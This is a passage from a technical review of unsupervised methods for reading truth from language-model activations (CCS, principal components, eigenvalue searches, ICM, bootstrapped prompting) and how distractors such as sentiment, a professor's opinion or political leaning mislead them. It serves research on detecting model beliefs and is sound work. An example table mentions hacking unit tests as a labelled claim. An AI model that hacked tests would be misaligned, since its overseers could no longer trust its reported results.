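Because of this difference, the failures with "Banana" and Alice might come from using a single template. Farquhar and colleagues checked by comparing one standard template with several on the three datasets that both their paper and the 2022 paper used. On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse for Chinchilla and T5-11B, and made no difference for T5-FLAN-XXL. It was slightly better for Chinchilla on IMDb, with less variation between seeds, and for T5-11B on DBpedia. The other results were about the same, so the team used one template for simplicity.

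The check justifies that choice on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't show whether several templates would help on TruthfulQA or when the prompt contains a distractor. They might help little in the Alice experiment if every template states her opinion, because her opinion would then vary between questions in all of them.

Both teams normalised each template separately, which prevents the template from becoming a distractor. If they had pooled the templates before subtracting the averages, a feature such as "written in template 3" XOR "ends in No" could have remained, just as the XOR with "Banana" did. Within a single template, that feature has one value in every "No" text and the opposite value in every "Yes" text, so subtracting each group's average removes it.

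### When a truth reading should change

Some changes in context should change a probe's truth reading. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond to the right changes. They placed a premise before a hypothesis and probed the hypothesis. In one example, the premise states that December is during the winter in New York, and the hypothesis is about whether the days there are shortest in December. The prompt calls the premise either "correct" or "incorrect".

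A model could reasonably accept the text's label for the premise or rely on its own judgement. If it accepts the label, calling the premise incorrect should make the hypothesis less likely, or at least no more likely. If it relies on its own judgement, the label shouldn't matter. In both cases, an unrelated premise should have no effect on how likely the hypothesis is.

The researchers tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B, another open model, with and without instruction tuning. Their hypotheses came from EntailmentBank, a set of school science facts, and SNLI, a set of picture descriptions. They wrote $p(h)$ for the probe's reading of the hypothesis alone and $p(h; q^+)$ for its reading after an affirmed premise. The error for an irrelevant premise $q'$ is

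$$E = \frac{\left|p(h; q') - p(h)\right|}{\left|p(h; q^+) - p(h)\right|}$$

If a relevant premise moves a reading from 0.50 to 0.78 and an irrelevant one moves it to 0.64, the error is 0.14/0.28 = 0.5. An error of 1 means the irrelevant premise had as much effect as the relevant one. The researchers used two kinds of irrelevant premise, one that replaced the original characters with random ones and one taken from elsewhere.

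CCS often failed to converge on their data and found quite different directions from layer to layer, so they added a variant, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), which looks for a plane across which the two halves of each pair are mirror images. They compared CCR with logistic regression and with mass-mean probing, which uses labelled statements to find the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate.

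| Probe | Premises in training | Accuracy after an affirmed premise (%) | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 93 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Mass-mean | No | 89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CCR (no labels) | No | 63 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 96 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean | Yes | 89 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CCR (no labels) | Yes | 87 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

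The probes, even those trained only on single statements, responded to relevant premises. But irrelevant premises had at least half as much effect as relevant ones, and sometimes as much or more. The "unrelated" premises in EntailmentBank are an imperfect test, because they were first selected as possibly relevant. The errors were similar on SNLI, where the prompt states that the unrelated premise describes a different picture. The measure is somewhat strict, because it counts every shift in either direction, including random ones that would cancel out on average.

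The probes also did not consistently follow either defensible approach. With logistic regression trained on single statements, hypotheses that follow from the premise averaged 0.50 alone, 0.78 after an affirmed premise and 0.59 after a denied one. If the model had treated the denied premise as false, the average after it should not have exceeded 0.50. If the model had ignored the label, the averages after affirmed and denied premises should have been the same. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo was more sensitive to the label than the original model, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards treating earlier assertions as true.

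They found no layer where a probe beat chance while ignoring the premise. This is evidence against the idea that the models separately represent what they would treat as true without the context, at least in a form these probes can read.

The directions also seem to affect the model's processing. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction. The probe's reading then fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premises, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them. This suggests that a truth direction can do more than correlate with truth, though the effect is modest and the researchers measured it with the same direction they had shifted along.

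Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistency could come from the probes or from the models. They think a flaw in any single probing method is a less likely explanation, because several methods show the same inconsistency. But all of these probes are linear and read the same token, so they could share a flaw. The errors fell considerably when training included premises, which suggests that part of the problem comes from how the researchers trained the probes.

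The labelled probes also responded to irrelevant text, which matters for the TruthfulQA argument. This sensitivity alone doesn't show that a labelled probe with 96% accuracy has found something unrelated to truth, so in PCA or CCS it is only a sign of unreliability. Showing that a probe has found a different feature requires a second score, like the one for Alice's opinion.

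## Sentiment where plausibility was wanted, and how salience can be measured

Researchers added "Banana" and Alice to the prompts, so they knew what the probes might find. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Stefan Schouten and Peter Bloem identified a distractor already in the data. On a dataset of everyday reasoning, the strongest direction they found tracked whether an answer was pleasant, not whether it was plausible. Their explanation also gives a more precise meaning to the claim that CCS finds whatever stands out.

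### Pleasant and unpleasant answers

The dataset is COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), one of the ten from 2022. Each prompt describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. For "The bar closed", the choices are "It was crowded" and "It was 3 AM". The two halves of the contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Schouten and Bloem trained 30 CCS probes with different seeds on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. At the answer token, the probes' accuracy ranged from 51% to 68%, with a median of 55%. The accuracy of the best probes suggests that the activations contain some information about plausibility, which most of the probes did not pick up.

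To see what stood out instead, they computed the direction along which the two halves of each pair were most strongly opposed (the method is explained below) and read the questions with the most extreme scores on it.

| Event | Answer with the higher score | Answer with the lower score | More plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests | His guests went hungry (3.2) | His guests were gracious (−2.3) | Lower |
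| The scientist conducted an experiment | She fabricated her data (3.9) | She validated her theory (−2.9) | Lower |
| The smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner (3.1) | I lit a candle (−2.2) | Higher |
| A man cut in front of me in the long line | I confronted him (2.3) | I smiled at him (−2.9) | Higher |

The unpleasant answer scores higher whether or not it is the sensible one. When neither answer is good or bad, the scores are near zero. For "I pushed the gas pedal", both "The car accelerated" and "The car door opened" scored below 0.4. The direction picked the correct answer only 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the second-strongest direction.

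Sentiment can satisfy the consistency loss because each COPA question has two answer choices. If one is pleasant and the other unpleasant, "the chosen answer is unpleasant" is true of exactly one half of the pair. Whether choice 1 is the unpleasant one is a yes-or-no property of the question, so Theorem 1 applies. Normalisation doesn't remove sentiment as long as the unpleasant answer is sometimes choice 1 and sometimes choice 2.

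Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading examples, without labelling the answers as pleasant or unpleasant, so there is no distractor accuracy for sentiment as there is for Alice's opinion. Several of the high-scoring answers, such as fabricating data or ripping a page out of a book, would also fit a feature for misbehaviour or damage. The evidence that the direction isn't plausibility is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is sentiment.

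### What each loss contributes

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two CCS losses, on five datasets where the full method works well. The table gives average accuracy over 30 seeds.

| Accuracy (%) | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
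| City locations | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDb | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

The confidence loss alone does nearly as well as both losses together, while the consistency loss alone does badly. This is surprising, because consistency was the property meant to identify truth. The last column shows a test of whether the confidence loss only stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A linear probe without a constant does that if its weights are all zero, or if it points along a direction in which the data don't vary. Fixing the length of the weight vector and removing the directions without variation ruled out both cases, but accuracy did not recover, so the confidence loss must have another effect.

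The researchers' explanation is that an output close to 0 or 1 requires a large score before the sigmoid. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the scores can grow only if the vector points in a direction along which the activations vary widely. The confidence loss therefore pulls the probe towards the first few principal components. On IMDb, probes trained only on the consistency loss had almost no overlap with those components, and full CCS probes had more. Probes trained only on the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component alone, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions.

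An example with one contrast pair and two directions shows why the consistency loss needs this pull. The pair's scores are far apart along the first direction and tiny along the second.

| Scores of the two halves | Probe's outputs | Consistency loss | Symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1.5 | 0.88 and 0.18 | 0.0040 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.525 and 0.525 | 0.0025 | 0.226 |

The first direction puts the halves on opposite sides of zero and the second puts them on the same side, but the second has the lower consistency loss. This is because any direction with little variation gives outputs near 0.5, which add up to about one whatever the direction represents. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum of the two scores should be small relative to their size. The confidence loss only approximates this, because it is lower for large scores whether or not they come from the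 intended feature.

The same pressure makes the outputs poor estimates of probability. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead, no matter how uncertain the model is.

The ablation covers only datasets where CCS already found the truth. On those datasets, the high-variance direction was the right one, so the confidence loss alone was enough. The same loss would presumably lead a probe to a distractor with higher variance, but the ablation did not include COPA.

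### The search as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem replaced the two losses with a direct calculation. Let $u$ and $v$ again be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction, after normalisation. They measure how widely the differences $u-v$ spread along that direction, then subtract the spread of the halves themselves:

$$S = \mathbb{E}[(u-v)^2] - \mathbb{E}[u^2] - \mathbb{E}[v^2] = -2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]$$

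The result is large when the halves lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. It differs from the variance that the top-component method maximises only in leaving out the two terms that reward spread of any kind. Three invented directions illustrate the difference:

| How the two halves vary | $u$ | $v$ | Variance of $u-v$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | ±4 | Opposite of $u$ | 64 | 32 |
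| Independently | ±6 | ±6, unrelated to $u$ | 72 | 0 |
| Always the same | ±8 | Same as $u$ | 0 | −128 |

The top-component method would choose the second direction, which doesn't contrast the halves at all. Maximising $S$ gives the first.

There is no need to try out directions one by one. If the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the normalised activations of the two halves, the matrix

$$M = -\left(X_+^{\top}X_- + X_-^{\top}X_+\right)$$

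contains the values of $S$ for every direction, up to a constant factor. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction with the largest $S$, the next is the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The calculation has no random starting point, so there are no seeds to disagree.

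They also tried a version that divides the spread of the differences by the spread of the halves instead of subtracting. Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS was stable. Where its accuracy varied across seeds, both fell between its worst and best results. On SNLI, for example, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90%, while the subtracting version reached 82% and the dividing one 73%. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already built a loss from the sums and differences of the two halves. With one setting, it produced weights very similar to those of CCS, and with another it did better, though that result was tentative.

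Neither eigenvalue method can distinguish truth from another feature that also flips between the halves. Suppose plausibility contributes ±3 and sentiment ±5, both perfectly opposed. Then $S$ is 18 for plausibility and 50 for sentiment, so sentiment ranks first. Dividing removes the advantage of size, but both features then get the maximum ratio of 2, so they tie. On COPA, the two versions scored 53% and 52%.

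### Using the eigenvalues to check a dataset

The method also shows how many directions have a large eigenvalue. If the contrast pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and on SNLI they decreased more gradually. The eigenvalues were consistently more spread out on the datasets where CCS was less reliable, which is a plausible reason for the disagreement between seeds.

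The main advantage of this check is that it doesn't need labels. But Schouten and Bloem compared the eigenvalues by eye, with no threshold for when one "stands out". A single large eigenvalue doesn't show that the feature is truth, since a strong enough distractor would also produce one. On COPA, they needed the correct answers to find that the second eigenvector tracked plausibility.

The calculation can also be used to look for several features deliberately. Each statement about a city had four versions, affirmed or negated and with the right or wrong country. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true with any negation removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation. The second feature is the XOR of truth and negation. Llama 2 therefore represented truth, negation and their XOR along three separate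 directions, as Shah had proposed for the label and the inserted word in Chinchilla.

### When truth is the second component

On COPA, the top-component method has the same problem as the eigenvalue method. Its first component predicts the correct answer 54% of the time and its second 71%. But truth can also fail to be the first component for a different reason. Schouten and Bloem ran the comparison at two tokens, the answer and the full stop after it.

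| Accuracy (%) by component | First | Second | Third | Fourth | CCS (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, answer | 99 | 63 | 55 | 41 | 99 |
| City locations, full stop | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 98 |
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94 | 47 | 51 | 50 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 93 |
| Comparisons, answer | 100 | 47 | 53 | 45 | 100 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 92 |
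| COPA, answer | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 55 |

One token later, at the full stop, truth drops from the first component to the second for the same model and city statements, and to the fourth for the comparisons. CCS still finds it. The researchers think the first component there is probably a direction with high variance overall, like the second row of the invented example above. The consistency loss penalises such a direction because the halves don't oppose each other along it. On COPA, the leading feature does flip between the halves, so the consistency loss can't exclude it.

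### How much work consistency does

These three datasets are an exception to the common finding that CCS does little better than methods without its special loss. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) argued for that finding using the 2022 results. It gives average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS, 69.8% for the bimodal salience search and 69.2% for the top-component method, so the simpler methods reach 98% and 97% of CCS's accuracy. Emmons had often heard researchers credit the results to the logical consistency loss, but almost never to the contrast pairs.

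Guessing scores 50%, so the raw percentages understate the gap. The simpler methods achieve 93% and 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing. CCS also varied less across prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 4.3 and 4.7. Emmons suggests that CCS's small accuracy advantage may not come from consistency, because CCS learns a constant that shifts the boundary between its two answers, whereas the other methods always divide at zero. A measure that doesn't depend on the boundary, such as AUC, would test this, but the 2022 comparison used accuracy.

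Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods question by question. They calculated how often CCS and PCA gave the same prediction, averaged over ten CCS seeds, and compared this with the agreement to be expected if the methods erred independently. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, that is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

so two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the questions. The observed agreement was higher in every case. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons, and also as a sign that results for current methods may carry over to future ones built on different principles.

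However, two classifiers can easily agree more than independence would predict, because some reviews are harder than others and any two reasonable classifiers will tend to fail on the same ones. A comparison with the agreement between CCS and a supervised probe, or between two seeds of CCS, would have been more informative. Stronger evidence is that on Chinchilla, clustering the differences with k-means did about as well as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report in their online announcement of the paper that k-means often had a higher average and always varied much less between seeds.

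The variance that PCA maximises also rewards opposition between the halves of a contrast pair, which is a problem for their treatment of PCA as a method that ignores consistency. Similar results from CCS and PCA therefore show that the 2022 CCS loss adds little to what contrast pairs already provide, but not that opposition between the halves is irrelevant. The results at the full stop suggest that it sometimes matters a great deal.

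### Low loss at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B, an open model with 60 layers, using facts about science and companies. Their contrast pairs were plainer, each made of a sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes with a hidden layer of 100 units reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, depending on the training run.

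| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probe had learned to recognise negation. It outputs nearly 1 for a plain sentence and nearly 0 for its negation, so the averaged prediction is "true" for almost every pair. About half of the plain sentences are false, so the accuracy is close to 50%. Normalisation is supposed to prevent this by subtracting the mean activation of each group, plain sentences and negations. A linear probe's average score before the sigmoid is then the same for both groups, so it could hardly produce outputs this far apart. A probe with a hidden layer can also use other differences between the groups, such as the shape of their distributions.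 Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other settings they tried, and expect that a better normalisation could hide the negation.

The failure at layer 52 is more like the one with COPA. The low loss means the outputs must mostly be near 0 or 1, and the averages imply that the probe calls roughly 40% of the plain sentences true. The probe therefore sorted the statements by some feature unrelated to their truth, and nobody identified that feature.

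Supervised probes also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained on labelled affirmative statements, scored 37–41% on negated scientific facts, worse than guessing. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised this to only 53–60%.

They also argue that coherence can never single out truth, and give the property "true and commonly believed" as an example. For any property, the probability that a sentence has it and the probability that it doesn't add up to one. But CCS checks whether the probe's outputs for a sentence and its negation add up to one. If a sentence is true but most people believe the opposite, neither it nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", so the probe would output 0 for both and the consistency loss would be 1. By contrast, CCS doesn't penalise plain "commonly believed", provided people have a majority view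 on every question, and Theorem 1 covers that case. So their conclusion holds, though not for every property they list.

### Whether "most salient" is a testable claim

Farquhar and colleagues summarise their experiments by saying that unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature. When they discuss their theorems, they describe this feature as the one "favoured by inductive biases", which makes the claim true by definition, since whatever training finds is what its biases favoured. In the experiments they instead judge prominence from PCA plots. The claim is then still true by construction for PCA, whose first component is the direction of greatest variance, but it could be false for CCS.

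Salience is also used to explain results after the fact. The team suggested, for instance, that T5-11B failed on DBpedia because the answer was "perhaps not salient enough". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* likewise suggests that some distractors may lower accuracy more than others because they are more salient. Both suggestions are reasonable, but if low salience is meant to explain a probe's failure, the evidence for it can't be the failure alone.

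Burns and colleagues proposed tests for salience that don't depend on CCS. They called truth salient because a researcher can often find it with only a little data, and because the top principal component or simple clustering often finds it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the word differently. Its method searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, and it fails on concepts that aren't "salient", meaning ones the model wouldn't connect with the task. To test this, the researchers preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Llama 70B did no better than chance. A model could easily represent "mentions the sun" with high variance and still fail this test, so results about salience in one sense don't carry over to the other.

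If salience means variance in the differences between halves, the full-stop results show that CCS doesn't always find the most salient feature, since it found truth in the second or fourth component. A more accurate claim is that CCS tends to find the feature with the highest variance among those that flip between the halves, which the eigenvalues measure. The COPA result fits this claim but doesn't establish it, because Schouten and Bloem didn't check whether their CCS probes tracked sentiment. The claim also describes only a tendency, because with the anti-capitalist Alice, nearly half of the CCS seeds gave her answer while PCA stayed with the correct topic.

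*Truth is Universal* reports how much variance the leading components explain, with the first accounting for about 60% for affirmative statements. These figures describe how many directions truth takes up, but they don't measure how strongly truth stands out against other features. The paper first averages the activations over the true statements and over the false ones on each topic, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth.

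*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) offers a better example of how to measure salience, though for a different kind of readout. It studies a "lens" that lists the words a model's representation of a subject makes available before anyone asks about a particular relation. The researchers measured salience separately, by having the model continue phrases such as "[subject] is best known for" for 90 tokens and checking whether the expected answer appeared. Across 14 relations, the rate at which it appeared predicted how often the lens had the answer among its top five words. The salience measurement used only generated text, not the lens, so the prediction could have failed.

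A similar test is possible for contrast pairs. Code a feature as $h_i = +1$ or $-1$ for each question, let $d_i$ be the normalised difference between the two halves, and compute

$$m_h = \mathbb{E}[h_i\, d_i]$$

If the features are balanced and independent, the squared length of $m_h$ is the variance that the feature adds to the differences. A researcher could compute it for truth and for the distractor on one set of questions, predict which feature CCS will find, and test the prediction by training probes on another set. Alice's repeated opinion would be a good case, because each repetition should strengthen her feature. The probes should switch from the review's sentiment to her view when the two features are about equally strong. The published repetition results can't show this switch because they cover only the probes' agreement with Alice.

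The prediction would have to be made for each dataset, because the strength of truth depends on the questions as well as the model. By the formula $q(1-q)$, a 10/90 split between the two answers leaves truth with only 36% of the variance it has in a balanced set. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* found that CCS degrades at about that split on RTE, as expected from this measure if other features kept their strength. Computing $m_h$ requires labels for both features, so it can be used to test the explanation in an experiment but not to find a distractor that nobody has thought of.

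## Agreement, politics and toxicity: the 2026 tests on Llama 3.1

The COPA results showed that ordinary data can contain a distractor that nobody added. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS looked for the same problem in maths solutions, political statements and news comments. Their paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compares CCS and the top-component method with prompting, which uses no probe, and with probes trained on labels from an easier task. If all of them fail in the same way, the CCS loss can't be the only cause.

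These tests use the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The base version has not been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt ends by asking whether a claim is true or false, and the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

### Labels that predict one another

Few-shot prompting differs from the zero-shot prompting of 2022 in that the model first sees some labelled examples, which usually helps but requires labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which the model supplies the labels itself. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, ICM computes the score

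$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

The first term is mutual predictability, which is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictory pairs of labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The paper illustrates the score with four claims about harmlessness. The first column of labels below comes from the paper, and the other two show labelings that should score low.

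| Claim | Best labels | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False |

None of the three columns contains a contradiction. The mixed labels follow no single idea, so the model can't easily predict one pair from the other. The reversed labels follow one rule, but that rule reverses the meaning of "harmless", and the model assigns them lower probability. ICM can therefore tell which group is true, which CCS can't do without help.

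Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this is less likely when the fall is larger or the search is further along.

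| Accuracy (%) | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is a maths solution correct?) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true?) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels are the correct answers for the first two datasets and one crowd worker's judgement for Alpaca. ICM's lead is large even though the CCS figures use the best layer and the better sign. On TruthfulQA, however, ICM's consistency rule uses the correct answers to decide which responses must share a label, so one obviously false response can settle the labels of several others.

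The ICM researchers present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, who had shown that many features satisfy simple consistency requirements. But labels that follow a distractor can also be mutually predictable. If the labels always agree with a professor named in the prompts, a capable model can work out the rule from some of the examples and predict the rest. Only the model's understanding of the word "true" gives it a reason to reject those labels, and the model may well expect a professor to be right. None of the ICM benchmarks included a distractor that could test this.

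ICM did no better than guessing on the poems about the sun, a task the researchers designed to be impossible because nobody could infer a preference for the sun from the question alone. In the Alice experiment, the question did specify the right answer, but something else in the prompt displaced it. The poem result therefore shows that ICM needs the task description to point to the right concept. It gives no evidence about what happens when a competing concept is also present.

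### Bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM

Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM on their new datasets. They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which also has the model label its own examples but replaces the search with a few rounds of prompting. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had developed it a month earlier in a study of why ICM works. In their version, the model

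1. labels a random subset of the examples with zero-shot prompts;
2. labels a new subset using prompts that each contain eight of those examples, half labelled "True" and half "False";
3. labels the test questions using prompts that contain 128 examples from the second round.

Shrivastava and colleagues replaced ICM partly because it was slow. At each step, ICM has the model predict every label chosen so far, so labelling $n$ examples takes at least about $n^2/2$ predictions, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples, even though the ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched their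 own.

The simpler method does nearly as well on standard benchmarks. Few-shot prompts with *random* labels closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and prompting with many correct labels, because they show the model what the task looks like. Bootstrapping combined with a consistency rule closed 83–100%. A researcher who mentored the follow-up work commented on the announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the results had made them doubt whether mutual predictability contributes much.

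Bootstrapping is an imperfect substitute for ICM. The results closest to training on correct labels used the consistency rule, which isn't in the 2026 tests' description of bootstrapping. ICM can also change an early label, whereas bootstrapping passes early mistakes on to the next round. If the first round follows a distractor, the examples in the second round will teach the model to follow it too. ICM might recover from such a start, since its accuracy with the 8B model on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when all its initial labels were wrong. But that test had no distractor to make the wrong labels look coherent.

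Other evidence suggests that ICM would share the problem. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe based on mutual predictability, which looks for labels that a classifier trained on some examples can predict for the others. The probe performed about as well as CCS. They concluded that mutual predictability, like the CCS confidence loss, rewards a wide gap between the two groups of activations, which a strong distractor can provide as easily as truth can.

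### Easy labels and ensembles

Some of the methods use labels, but only from an easier task. The researchers train the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then apply it unchanged to maths solutions or politics. Adding more labelled datasets made little difference in preliminary tests on maths with the distractors. A combined method trains one probe with both a supervised loss on the easy statements and the CCS loss on the hard questions. The researchers hope that the hard questions supply the candidate features and the easy labels exclude the wrong ones.

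Ensembles start from the possibility that truth is among the features an unsupervised method can find, but isn't the first. This was the case for COPA, where it was the second principal component. The team combined 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading principal components, by adding up their scores. They set the weights in two ways:

- Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the directions one at a time, reversing any direction that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, so that the directions don't cancel out.
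- Easy-to-hard weighting measures how well each direction ranks the easy statements. A direction with AUC $A_k$ receives the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(A_k - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

A direction with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance (0.5). But if the other 127 directions in an ensemble are all at chance, it still has only 30% of the total weight. At the same weight, directions with larger scores also influence the sum more. The team tried to correct for this by rescaling every direction to have the same variance, but accuracy fell on the maths problems with a professor's opinion. Rescaling may have amplified the many minor components that carry mostly noise, so the result doesn't show that the high-variance directions were the right ones.

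### A professor, extra punctuation or a change of tense

In the maths test, the one with the professor, the model judges which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem is more correct. Language models wrote both solutions, one correct and one incorrect. In separate experiments, the team added each of three features, one of them the professor's agreement, to a randomly chosen solution, so that the feature was unrelated to correctness.

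| Feature | What the team changed | Typical loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt mentions a professor who gives the same answer as the chosen solution | More than 10 |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Less than 5 |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 |

The figures are relative to each method's accuracy on the unmodified problems, and they hold for most but not all of the methods. The professor therefore disrupted prompting and easy-to-hard probes as well as CCS.

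The size of a loss depends on how well the method did before. Suppose a method is right on a share $c$ of the unmodified problems and starts to follow the professor on a random share $s$ of them. Its accuracy becomes

$$(1-s)\,c + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

A loss of 10 points means that it follows the professor on a third of the problems if $c = 0.8$, and on two thirds if $c = 0.65$. However, guessing on those problems would cause the same loss, and the maths results don't include a score for agreement with the professor like the one for Alice's opinion.

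*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* attributes the ranking of the three features to salience, but the professor's opinion is also evidence about the answer, while exclamation marks and verb tenses are hardly evidence of anything. Professors are usually right about school maths, and nothing in the prompt reveals that this one is right only half the time. A model that can't check the solution in one step could reasonably give some weight to "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 42". This would be expected to produce the same ranking even if the professor's opinion didn't stand out in the activations. A prompt that described the professor as guessing at random would help to separate the two explanations.

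This is still a failure, because the probes are meant to recover what the model can work out for itself when people's opinions are unreliable. But it affects how to fix them, since removing a conspicuous but irrelevant feature is a different problem from getting a model to disregard testimony.

Punctuation probably had a smaller effect than the equally irrelevant words inserted in the 2023 experiment because of its position in the prompt. In 2023, "Banana" or "Shed" was the last word of the text, where the team recorded the activations. The punctuation is in the middle of the prompt, followed by a claim and a question, so the activations at the last token probably contain much less information about it.

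### Political leaning and toxicity

The other two datasets needed no inserted features. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels such as "toxic" and "sexually explicit". The prompt specifies the target feature. For example, the same political statement can be followed by the claim that it "is politically left-wing" or "is factually correct".

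A truth detector should give different readings for these two claims. If the statement is false and left-wing, the first claim is true and the second is false. A probe that tracks political leaning regardless of the claim would look like an excellent truth detector with the first prompt, and only the second prompt would show that it isn't one. The main strength of this design is that it uses both prompts on the same texts.

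When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. The next table shows the results when the prompts asked for the other feature.

| Method | Labels used in training | Asked for factual accuracy, matched better | Asked for sexual explicitness, matched better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | None | Political leaning | Sexual explicitness |
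| CCS and top-component method | None | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| CCS combined with easy labels | Number comparisons | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| Ensembles of random probes | None, or number comparisons | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
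| Ensembles of principal components | None, or number comparisons | Factual accuracy | Toxicity, or both about equally |

Only ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning, and only bootstrapped prompting avoided toxicity. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably. Without labels, a user could not know in advance which of the two methods to trust on a third dataset.

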